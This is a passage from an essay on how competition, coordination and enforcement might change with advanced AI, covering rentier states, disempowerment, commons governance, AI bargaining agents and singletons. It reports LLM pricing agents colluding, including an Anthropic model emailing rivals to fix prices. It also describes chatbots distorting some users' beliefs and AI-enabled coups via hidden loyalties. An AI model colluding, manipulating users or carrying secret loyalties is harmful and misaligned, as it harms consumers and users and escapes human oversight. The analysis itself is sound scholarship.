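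Andersen and Ross argued in 2014 that oil wealth began to harm democracy in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and started to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. A government that owned its country's AI systems would be closer to a rentier state than one that had to tax private companies able to move elsewhere.

Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that oil wealth weakens democracy. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is. This gives some hope to countries that have strong institutions before AI becomes their main source of income. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, and the government still needs police officers and soldiers. Oil can replace tax revenue, but advanced AI might also replace workers, police officers and soldiers. The history of oil therefore can't show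 how a democracy would fare if its government no longer needed its people.

### What votes can still do

Voters restrain a government by threatening to replace it. This threat doesn't depend on what they earn, since a person without a job has as many votes as a billionaire. In the spending example, a majority could vote for a 10 percent tax on the 900 that people don't control. That would give them another 90, raising their spending from 100 to 190, or from 10 to 19 percent of the total. Votes could therefore undo much of the economic loss.

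Elections work only if officials count the votes honestly and the losing side leaves office. A president who ignores an election needs thousands of people to go along with him, and many of them might refuse. If he could use machines to govern and put down protests, fewer people could stop him by refusing. People would still have the right to vote but less power to enforce the result.

Alexander argues that technology makes propaganda more effective, because parties and think tanks keep learning how to exploit voters' prejudices, while far fewer people work on making voters harder to fool. In his worst case, a ruling party can produce unlimited charisma on demand. But rival parties would probably have similar tools, and voters could use AI to check what politicians tell them. His fear is most convincing where one party controls both the technology and the media.

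The two dangers differ in how easily people could recover from them. Voters who fell for propaganda could change their minds at the next election. But if a government had stopped holding honest elections and no longer needed anyone's cooperation, people would have no obvious way to remove it.

### Culture

Culture shapes what people want, and therefore how they vote and what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, ideas and customs could spread only through people. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling quarrels, helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones could also thrive, but a belief that destroyed its followers eventually died out. If AI systems can create, pass on and respond to ideas by themselves, a destructive idea might no longer depend on human survival to spread.

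An early example of a pattern spreading through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions can now make unrelated models behave like Sydney. It did little harm, though, and AI companies now train their products to avoid such behaviour, which shows that people can still suppress a pattern they dislike.

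The paper compares the likely future of human culture to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Artists in these cultures have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human art and stories might similarly flourish while AI produced most of what people and other AI systems read and watched.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such a loss of influence in individual lives. Two of them had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Another Claude model rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them.

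Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. In 0.048 percent, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent, they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

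The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to mislead users or take over their decisions, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. These figures could be too low, since users who regret taking advice may never return to the chatbot to say so. The ratings were also fairly rough. Over 95 percent came within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, so moderate cases could have been confused with severe ones. The study didn't compare AI with friends, newspapers or other sources of advice, so it can't show whether people would have made better decisions without AI.

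More worryingly, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval may therefore make it worse for users, much as training for sales made language models slightly less truthful in El and Zou's experiment. The share of conversations with this potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues warn that this may be because different people were leaving feedback or because users had come to trust AI more.

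These are harms to individuals, and most people in the study were in no such danger. The harms become relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument if many voters or officials start taking their opinions from the same few systems. The study contains no evidence that this has happened.

### How the losses reinforce one another

People who lose influence in one area may be able to use another to win it back. Voters can regulate companies, customers can boycott a firm that supports a dictator, and a free press can expose both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one area can also be used to reduce people's influence in another. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company with far greater profits could do the same.

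Rescuing people through government payments can also make them vulnerable to the government. Suppose the voters in the spending example pass their tax, so that 90 of the 190 they spend comes from the government. The state they used to support with their taxes now supports them, and it could try to silence critics by threatening to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden: people rely more on the state because the economy fails to serve them, just as the state needs them less.

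How serious this problem is depends on how the government pays people. The government could threaten anyone whose monthly payment an official could cancel. Alexander imagines governments giving everyone part of the automated economy. If each citizen's part were shares in a fund that courts protected, cutting off one person would be harder, provided the courts could stand up to the government.

### Resistance

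In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out how people would respond. He says its feedback loops only ever make matters worse, as if society would not resist its own decline. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the union of American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

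Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has strong protections for workers and could soften the blow of lost jobs, while China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Fear of advanced AI might also transform politics before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, the point at which some people expect AI to transform the world. A forecast of disempowerment could then frighten people into preventing it.

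This criticism is fair to anyone who treats disempowerment as inevitable, but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes on AI and ways to strengthen democracy, and say that people can still intervene. They doubt that such measures will last, because companies will gain by evading them and countries that reject them may overtake countries that adopt them. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 10 percent, the second will be about seven times as large as the first after 30 years. In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI. Different national approaches therefore protect people only if the cautious countries can survive alongside the others.

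Jedlička's examples are also mixed evidence for his case. The machine-breakers mostly failed, and he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. He concedes that governments may suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that many people whose jobs depend on AI would defend it.

The screenwriters did better. They won limits on how studios could use AI by striking while the studios still needed people to write scripts. If a studio could make equally popular films without writers, a strike would not hurt it. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while a walkout can still do damage, but at that stage most workers have lost too little to want to walk out. Anything they do win must last after their bargaining power is gone, so someone other than the workers must be able to enforce it.

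## Agreements and their enforcement

Coordination needs both an agreement and a way to enforce it, but the enforcer need not be a government. In one of Alexander's examples, students shun classmates who cheat in exams, so cheaters face a penalty even if no teacher notices. The fish farmers' pact had no such penalty, so it collapsed once one farmer, Mike, stayed out.

An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 a month. A fine will deter him only if the fine multiplied by the chance of catching him in a given month is more than $299.

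| Chance of catching a cheat each month | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $299 |
| 50% | $598 |
| 10% | $2,990 |
| 1% | $29,900 |

The last fine is more than three and a half years of an honest owner's income. A larger fine would not further deter an owner who could never pay this one, so fines fail to deter where detection is very rare.

On a lake without a court, the owners could threaten to abandon the pact as soon as they find anyone cheating. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much an owner values a dollar next month compared with a dollar now, and let *k* be the number of months until the others notice. An honest owner earns $700 every month. A cheat earns $999 for *k* months and then nothing, because all thousand farms pollute. When an owner adds up both streams of income, honesty pays if:

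700 ≥ 999(1 − δᵏ), or δᵏ ≥ 299/999 ≈ 0.30

If the others notice cheating after one month, a δ of 0.30 is enough to deter it. The required δ rises to 0.82 if they take six months and 0.90 if they take twelve. In each case, a dollar on the day of discovery must be worth at least 30 cents to the owner today. An owner who discounts the future by 10 percent a year would stay honest even if discovery took twelve years. But one who has a 5 percent chance of going out of business each month has a δ of at most 0.95, and he will cheat if he expects to go undetected for two years.

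The threat to abandon the pact is also hard to believe. One cheat costs each of the others $1 a month, while carrying out the threat would cost each of them $699, so they would be tempted to overlook him. The threat is also dangerous in a large group, because filters sometimes break. Suppose each filter has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given month, and the other owners mistake any failure for cheating. A pact among ten owners would have an 89 percent chance of lasting a year, while a pact among a thousand would have a chance of about six in a million. Large groups therefore need a penalty that falls only on the cheat.

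### How technology changes the sums

Technology can change how soon others notice a breach, how much a cheat gains and how many people must agree. Any pact, including one among AI developers, depends on these quantities. A sensor in every outflow pipe would cut *k* from months to hours. A filter that cost $100 a month instead of $300 would cut the gain from cheating to $99, and δᵏ would need to be only 0.10.

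New technology can also make cheating more tempting. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that replace workers with AI even though laid-off workers buy less. Suppose a firm saves $70 by replacing a worker who costs $100 with AI that costs $30. If she recovers 30 percent of her lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. In an industry of ten equal firms, the firm that dismissed her bears only $3.50 of this loss.

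The firm gains by automating any job for which setting up the AI costs less than $66.50, but the owners as a group lose if it costs more than $35. If AI also lets a firm produce more, each firm has a further reason to automate because it hopes to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all the firms automate.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would hold without outside enforcement. They recommend taxing each automated task by the amount of harm that automating it does to the other firms, which is $31.50 in this example. But the firms in their model choose only once. Firms that could watch one another for years might keep an agreement for the same reason that patient fish farmers might.

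Having more parties can make an agreement harder to reach, even before anyone has a chance to cheat. Nintil proposes a contract that binds the fish farmers only if all thousand sign, with a court to fine anyone who then breaks it. An owner can expect $700 a month if he signs and nothing if he refuses, since a single refusal leaves everybody with nothing. But this gives every owner a veto. One stubborn owner could demand money from the other 999, who would be better off paying him up to $700 each than losing the contract. Nintil notes that the owners' total income would still be $700,000, and leaves it to the courts to decide whether he had a right to pollute. But if two owners each demanded $400 from everybody else, the others would have to pay $800 each to keep a contract worth $700 to them, and would do better to give up.

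Lowering the threshold removes the veto but brings back Mike's problem. If the contract binds once 900 owners sign, those who sign earn $600 each and the hundred who stay out earn $900 each, so every owner would rather be one of the hundred.

### Commons that lasted

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had solved such problems themselves. She found pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries, along with others where the users had failed. Many scholars had thought that a shared resource would be ruined unless the state controlled it or private owners divided it up.

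In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by counting cows. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey ended fights over the best fishing spots by listing the spots and drawing lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved to the next spot, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisher who took a good spot out of turn would meet the boat that was entitled to it, so the fishers caught cheating immediately and with almost no effort.

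Ostrom identified eight design principles that the lasting systems had in common:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of those who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
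- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government respects their right to make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups manage local matters within larger ones.

According to Ostrom, small first penalties can work because most users are willing to obey as long as they believe that others do. This holds even though, by the enforcement calculation, a $20 fine would not deter an owner who gains $299. An offender who pays a small fine learns that people are watching and that the next fine will be larger, and the fine reassures everyone else. Small first fines also keep a group from collapsing just because a filter breaks.

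In a 2010 review of 91 studies, Michael Cox and colleagues found that the evidence generally supported Ostrom's principles. But the principles do not show how often self-government succeeds. Ostrom concentrated on resources within a single country, used by 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on them. These users expect to deal with one another for decades, so they have a high δ, and they can often see what their neighbours are doing.

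Clear boundaries also mean keeping other people out, so a community that governs itself without a state can still rely on force. A reader of Nintil cites the fishers of Port Lameron Harbour in Canada, another of Ostrom's cases, who claim eleven miles of coast and more than thirteen miles out to sea. They defend this territory against outsiders, which the reader calls coercion.

### Two treaties

No court can reliably fine states, yet some treaties have held. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and production of the chemicals it originally covered has fallen by about 99 percent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors, but soon after signing, the country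 secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Cheating on the ozone treaty brought little gain. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. Rich countries also expected the savings from preventing skin cancer alone to justify cutting their own emissions. Poorer countries got extra time to comply, as well as money from a common fund.

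The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out, by barring members from trading in the chemicals with them. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this ban was crucial. A country that stayed out lost more of its market with each new member, whereas Mike, on the lake, earns more when everyone else signs.

Air measurements also revealed cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace much of the increase to eastern China. China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The discovery took years, but producers could not prevent it by keeping inspectors out.

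The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no trade penalty. Laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment as those that make weapons, so even a visitor might not recognise a violation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after one of the programme's leading scientists defected in 1989. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

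Other members may have obeyed because they thought germ weapons were immoral or of little military use. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The convention may also have deterred some governments, though this is hard to observe. But it offered little protection against a government that wanted the weapons and could hide them. The other members' threat to abandon the pact is especially weak in such cases, because a state that hides a decisive weapon for long enough may no longer care how they respond.

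### Watching ships from space

Satellites are making some hidden activity easier to detect. Many fishing ships carry transmitters that broadcast their position, but a captain can turn the transmitter off. Radar satellites can still detect the ship, even at night or through cloud. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared five years of radar images with the broadcasts and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Some of these vessels were fishing legally, since not every country requires a transmitter.

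Suppose an illegal trip earns a ship $50,000. If patrol boats catch one such trip in a hundred, the fine must exceed $5 million to make these trips unprofitable on average, which may be more than the ship is worth. If satellites help the boats catch one in four, a fine above $200,000 is enough.

Even when technology detects a violation, someone must still enforce the penalty. In 2020, Jaeyoon Park and colleagues used several kinds of satellite to identify more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin that had fished in North Korean waters in 2017, in apparent violation of UN sanctions, but only governments could stop them. Under an international agreement in force since 2016, ports can refuse to let suspect ships land their catch. Ports that enforce the agreement lose business to ports that don't, so the ports need to coordinate too.

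### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how competitors could keep an agreement without fines or repeated dealings. Each player submits a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

Suppose a pond has only two fish farms. Each earns $1,000 a month before costs, a filter costs $300, and a farm without one does $200 of damage to itself and $200 to its neighbour. The table gives the first owner's income, then the second's.

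| | Second owner filters | Second owner pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| First owner filters | $700, $700 | $500, $800 |
| First owner pollutes | $800, $500 | $600, $600 |

Each owner earns $100 more by polluting, whatever the other does, so both pollute and earn $600. Suppose each instead hands control of his filter to a program that runs the filter if the other owner's program is identical to it and switches the filter off otherwise. Because the programs match, both filters run and both owners earn $700. If one owner submits a different program, his neighbour's filter switches off, and the most he can earn is $600. Neither owner can gain by changing his program, even if they play only once.

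The rule is fragile, since an extra space in one program would make both farms pollute. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues suggested a more tolerant rule in 2014, under which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them. But reading code does not guarantee a fair result. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone, and some of these outcomes heavily favour one side.

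Each owner must also know that the program he reads is the one running and that his neighbour cannot bypass it with a hidden pipe. Today's AI agents are harder to check because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers, which nobody can yet read as a rule to prove what the agent will do. Program equilibrium therefore suits simple software that controls money or machines better than it suits an AI negotiator.

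### Bargaining by AI agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people could settle externalities among themselves. If a factory gains $500 from smoke that does its neighbour $800 of harm, the neighbour could pay it $600 to stop, and both would be better off. But finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal usually costs too much. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce these transaction costs. In a thesis for a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) envisions agents that negotiate for people and also verify that others keep their word.

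Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, imagines the result in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity. In one example, a family whose child has asthma has an AI agent that sets a high price for diesel lorries to use their street, and a delivery lorry's agent either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, the other agents drop their prices to clear the road. In another example, ten thousand residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting more pollution.

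Krier recognises that some people will hold out for more. He suggests that when a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, each owner should privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software should combine these sums into one offer. He thinks owners would then do best to answer honestly, because a higher figure might prevent the deal and would not increase their own payment.

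The second part of that claim is doubtful. Suppose 100 owners would each accept $10,000, and the developer would pay up to $2 million in total. If one owner asks for $15,000 and the software sets the same price for everyone, the total is $1.5 million. The developer still agrees, and the owner gains $5,000 by lying. But if enough owners exaggerate, one will eventually ask too much and the deal will fail. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone has a veto and keeps their true price secret, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead can fall towards zero as the group grows. Faster communication doesn't solve this, because the owners have a reason to hide their true prices.

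Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the value they claim. With a 2 percent annual tax, an owner who tried to block a development by claiming that her house was worth $10 million would owe $200,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also punish a poor widow who truly would not leave her home at any price.

Bargaining can fail even when no one has private information. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts a proof that three or more parties may never settle on an efficient deal. Suppose three neighbours can gain $120 if all of them cooperate, but any two can gain $90 without the third. If they split the $120 equally, each gets $40, so two of them can leave and take $45 each. The third, left with nothing, can offer one of them $50 to switch. However they divide the $120, some pair gets less than $90 and has a reason to leave. Coase replied that such examples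 had not changed his views, and a contract with a penalty for leaving would end the cycle. But the deal would then depend on enforcement again. In *Coasean Keep-away*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers add that transaction costs can be high even when there are few parties and they can talk freely.

Better agents may also get better deals. Krier says a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, and he proposes vouchers that would give everyone a basic agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents differ. The company had AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its employees, with no human involvement once trading began. The employees carried out the deals from one market, in which all the agents used the same model. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

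In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as other people did, and 11 of the 28 who had a different model in each market preferred the results they got with Haiku.

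The participants were volunteers from one company trading small items, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents lost money to users of stronger ones. Vouchers for a basic agent would not prevent this if richer people could buy a better one.

The fish farmers are all alike, which makes $700 each an obvious agreement. Many real disputes are between parties in unequal positions. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiated their own contracts in a bargaining game and did poorly when positions were unequal. Who pays also depends on who has the right to start with. Residents must pay for clean air if factories have the right to pollute, but factories must pay residents for permission if they don't. Krier leaves it to existing law and democratic politics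 to decide who starts with the right.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from readers on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay. One worried that a powerful agent could trick the payment system and bribe whoever came to investigate. Another argued that some friction is useful because effort shows that people mean what they say. AI has made customised job applications so easy to send that employers learn less from receiving one.

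Krier's answer on enforcement is that an agent could deposit the payment in advance, and software could release it when the lorry passes. This should work for small payments and acts that a sensor can confirm. For everything else he relies on the state, which must enforce contracts and forbid what nobody should be able to buy, such as the release of a deadly pathogen. Even perfect bargaining would not remove the incentive to cheat, so the firms in the layoff trap could negotiate for free and still break their agreement.

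### Agreements that hurt outsiders

Some competitive races benefit people outside them. When two petrol stations undercut each other, drivers gain at the owners' expense. An agreement between the owners to stop competing would also be coordination, but it would make drivers pay more for petrol.

Quick detection helps such agreements as much as it helps good ones. Suppose each of two stations earns $1,000 a day at a high price, one that undercuts the other earns $1,800 a day until its rival responds, and each earns $200 a day in the price war that follows. A secret discount that lasts a month earns the undercutter an extra $24,000. If the rival's software detects the discount within an hour, the gain is about $33, while each day of the price war costs the undercutter $800.

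Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without instructions to collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment in which simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market and repeated whatever had earned the most. The algorithms could not send messages. With two sellers, they earned on average about 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The figure fell to 56 percent with four sellers. When the researchers forced one of two algorithms to cut its price, the other had learned to punish the cut by lowering its own price, and the two then gradually returned to the high price.

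Those algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which made the danger seem remote. Language models learn about business from their training data and need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. Within 300 rounds the agents were charging well above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival sells more, but still above the competitive level.

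In a 2026 simulation by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine business and emailed its competitors to propose fixing prices. Such emails give a prosecutor evidence of a kind that Calvano's algorithms did not leave. Competition law in most countries requires some kind of agreement or contact between firms, so it may not cover software that punishes price cuts without communicating.

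Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, but had to infer from price patterns which ones used pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software, as would be expected if they were colluding.

Nintil is more sympathetic to cartels and praises makers of older television tubes for jointly managing their industry's decline. In 2012 the European Commission fined companies in that industry about €1.5 billion for fixing prices and dividing up markets. The arrangement may have spared the firms ruinous competition, but the manufacturers who bought the tubes had no say in it. Whether coordination helps outsiders depends on what the members agree to stop doing. A pact among fish farmers to keep their lake clean, for example, could also benefit swimmers.

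### Enforcers compete too

Alexander's main reservation about coordination is that enforcers have their own incentives. Governments, schools and churches consist of people who compete for jobs and status, so they can fall into the same traps as everyone else.

Better detection makes enforcers harder to corrupt, provided they can't tamper with the sensors. If inspectors on the lake catch one cheat in ten, the fine must exceed $2,990 to deter cheating, and a cheat who is caught would rather pay the inspector any smaller bribe. If sensors catch half of all cheats, the fine can be about $600, and the largest bribe worth paying falls to the same amount.

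In Törbel, the official who caught an offender kept half the fine. If an inspector on the lake kept half of a $2,990 fine, he would refuse a bribe of less than $1,495, but any bribe between $1,495 and $2,990 would leave both him and the cheat better off. If he kept the whole fine, no bribe would be worth taking, but he would gain by accusing innocent owners. Ostrom's cheap and quick way to settle disputes would help by letting accused owners appeal.

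Governments also compete with one another. A fishing company can register its ships in a country that rarely inspects them, and a country that starts inspecting may lose the registration fees. Nintil replies that such races to the bottom are less common than Alexander suggests. It cites research that found none in air pollution, but also a study that found one in laws protecting employees. The outcome probably depends on how easily a business can move and how much voters care about what they would lose. A world government would end competition between countries, but its officials would still compete for power.

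An enforcer with nobody above it is the hardest to restrain. A ruler can't make a binding promise because no court can force him to keep it, a problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu has studied and Krier discusses. Krier hopes that public records and automatic audits would deter abuses. But an audit only detects an abuse, and someone must still punish it.

Nintil doubts that even a constitution can limit a government through incentives alone. It argues that people's beliefs about what is just ultimately restrain rulers, an idea it takes from the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie. Those beliefs can restrain a ruler only while he needs people who could refuse his orders, and machines may end that need.

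## A single authority above the competitors

When rivals coordinate, there is always a risk that one will break the agreement or that its enforcer will abuse its power. A singleton, meaning a single authority at the highest level, would remove the rivals. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies could defy it.

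### Bostrom's argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

1. Unchecked competition may favour minds that do nothing but work, or that have no experiences, over minds that live well.
2. If so, people can prevent the loss only by stopping such minds from arising or by changing the rules so that minds that live well do best.
3. Nobody can reliably stop such minds from arising.
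4. Changing the rules costs output, so a state that did it alone would lose to states that didn't.
5. Only an authority without rivals could therefore keep the new rules in place.

He does not claim that the first premise is true, only that we have no strong reason to accept or reject it.

The third premise is plausible even if error-checking makes every copy of a mind exact, because minds also change as they learn and acquire new abilities. Some people alive today would already happily copy themselves without limit and give up all leisure. Preventing every change in minds might require a society to ban experimentation, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself.

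Taxes could change the rules of competition at a lower cost than a ban. For example, once copied workers earn only $1 an hour, a tax of 10 cents an hour on those that never stop working would cancel their advantage over those that spend a tenth of their time on music. Bostrom would leave harmless competitors alone. Robots that own property and feel nothing might even increase the resources available to everyone else.

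People who value music could pay for it themselves, but he gives three reasons to doubt this would be enough. More productive rivals might rob them, or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour. Over a very long time, the music lovers or their descendants might come to want something else. And if a million people want music to survive, each can leave the others to pay for it.

The fourth premise implies that a state that protected music would lose ground to its rivals, as kind firms do. If the state and a rival started with equal output, and the state grew by 8 percent a year while the rival grew by 10 percent, the state would have only 14 percent of their combined output after a century. Its leaders might abolish the tax long before then, once they saw the state falling behind. Alexander makes the same point about a well-run country that bans dangerous research, because it would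 still face foreign armies, companies and diseases.

### What could count as a singleton

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance of great powers or a superintelligent machine. It could also exist without a central office, if every advanced culture came to share the same basic goals or if a single self-enforcing moral code applied everywhere.

Suppose a trader can gain $10 by cheating, but followers of a moral code refuse to deal with cheats. Losing their business would cost her $30 if everyone followed the code, and proportionally less if fewer did, so cheating stops paying once more than a third of people follow it. From then on, everyone else has a reason to join.

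A singleton need not make everyone live alike. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background rules and is otherwise almost impossible to notice. He thinks it more likely than not that some kind of singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to cities to nations and international organisations.

### Alexander's gardener

Alexander proposes a superintelligent AI that shares human values and protects them everywhere. He calls it a gardener because it would remove threats to those values as a gardener removes weeds. His plan depends on one AI improving itself so quickly that no other could catch up. If several AIs improved that quickly at the same time, he expects they would compete and humanity would lose.

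Alexander presents the choice as a trade-off between discoordination and tyranny. A society with one person in charge can escape every trap but may end up with a Stalin, while a society with nobody in charge avoids that risk but stays in every trap. He calls this a very hard problem and thinks critics have been unfair to monarchy. He suggests that a king has already won every competition, so nothing forces him to sacrifice what he values. By the end of the essay, however, Alexander has settled on the gardener.

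### Alternatives to a singleton

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three other things that could stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers.

Strong coordination overlaps with Bostrom's lasting alliance. Assadi himself is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under its loose confederation from 1781 to 1789. But an advantage for defenders is a real exception to Bostrom's fourth premise, since a group that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is less productive. Some Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over the mainland, probably because farmers had no ships that could reach them for most of that time.

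Bostrom would still see a great loss if safe islands survived but competitors who valued nothing took everything beyond them. So his conclusion is stronger if the goal is to use most of the universe well than if it is to keep some good lives going.

Assadi also offers a way to estimate the danger. Suppose each of the three protections has a 40 percent chance of existing if the earlier ones fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. For that to fall below 1 percent, each protection would need a chance of almost 80 percent. The chance that all three fail is a minimum for the danger only if competition is certain to decide the future without them. Christiano's patient competitors, who copy the winning strategy and spend later, are a reason to doubt that.

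### Whether a ruler escapes competition

Several readers of Alexander's essay objected that a king's power is never permanently secure, because he can always lose the support of his generals. They cited *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every ruler depends on some group of supporters, and that dictators and democrats differ mainly in the size of that group.

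Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If he needs the support of 1,000 generals and officials, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs the support of ten million voters, the same money is only $100 each, and he will usually win more support by building roads. But a dictator who spends the generals' money on roads invites a rival to offer them more. So he is trapped too, and sacrifices his people's welfare to stay in power.

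This is a good objection to Alexander's king. It has less force against the gardener, because a machine that ran its own factories and defences would not need generals. But that also means nobody could restrain it by refusing to cooperate, so the outcome would depend on whether it started with the right goals and kept them. Assadi explains that it might keep them because software does not age and an operator could reset a system that had drifted, though both would preserve a bad goal equally well.

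A human ruler with obedient machines would also need fewer supporters. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or break into an opponent's computers.

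The number of accomplices matters because any of them might talk. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 1 percent chance of exposing him. If he approaches 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes him is about one in 23,000, but if he approaches ten, it is about 90 percent. (Real people would not decide so independently, since they are more willing to join a plot they expect to succeed.) Davidson and colleagues recommend inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties, building systems that refuse to help with coups, and sharing access to powerful systems so that institutions can check one another. All three are meant to restore the obstacle that plotters face when they need many people.

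AI might also let one country overpower the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95. That figure is too high, because Britain's output grew about seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 percent to about 76. Reaching 95 would require more than a hundredfold. Even then, nuclear weapons might protect much poorer rivals, unless the leading country found a way to block those weapons.

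### Competition inside the singleton

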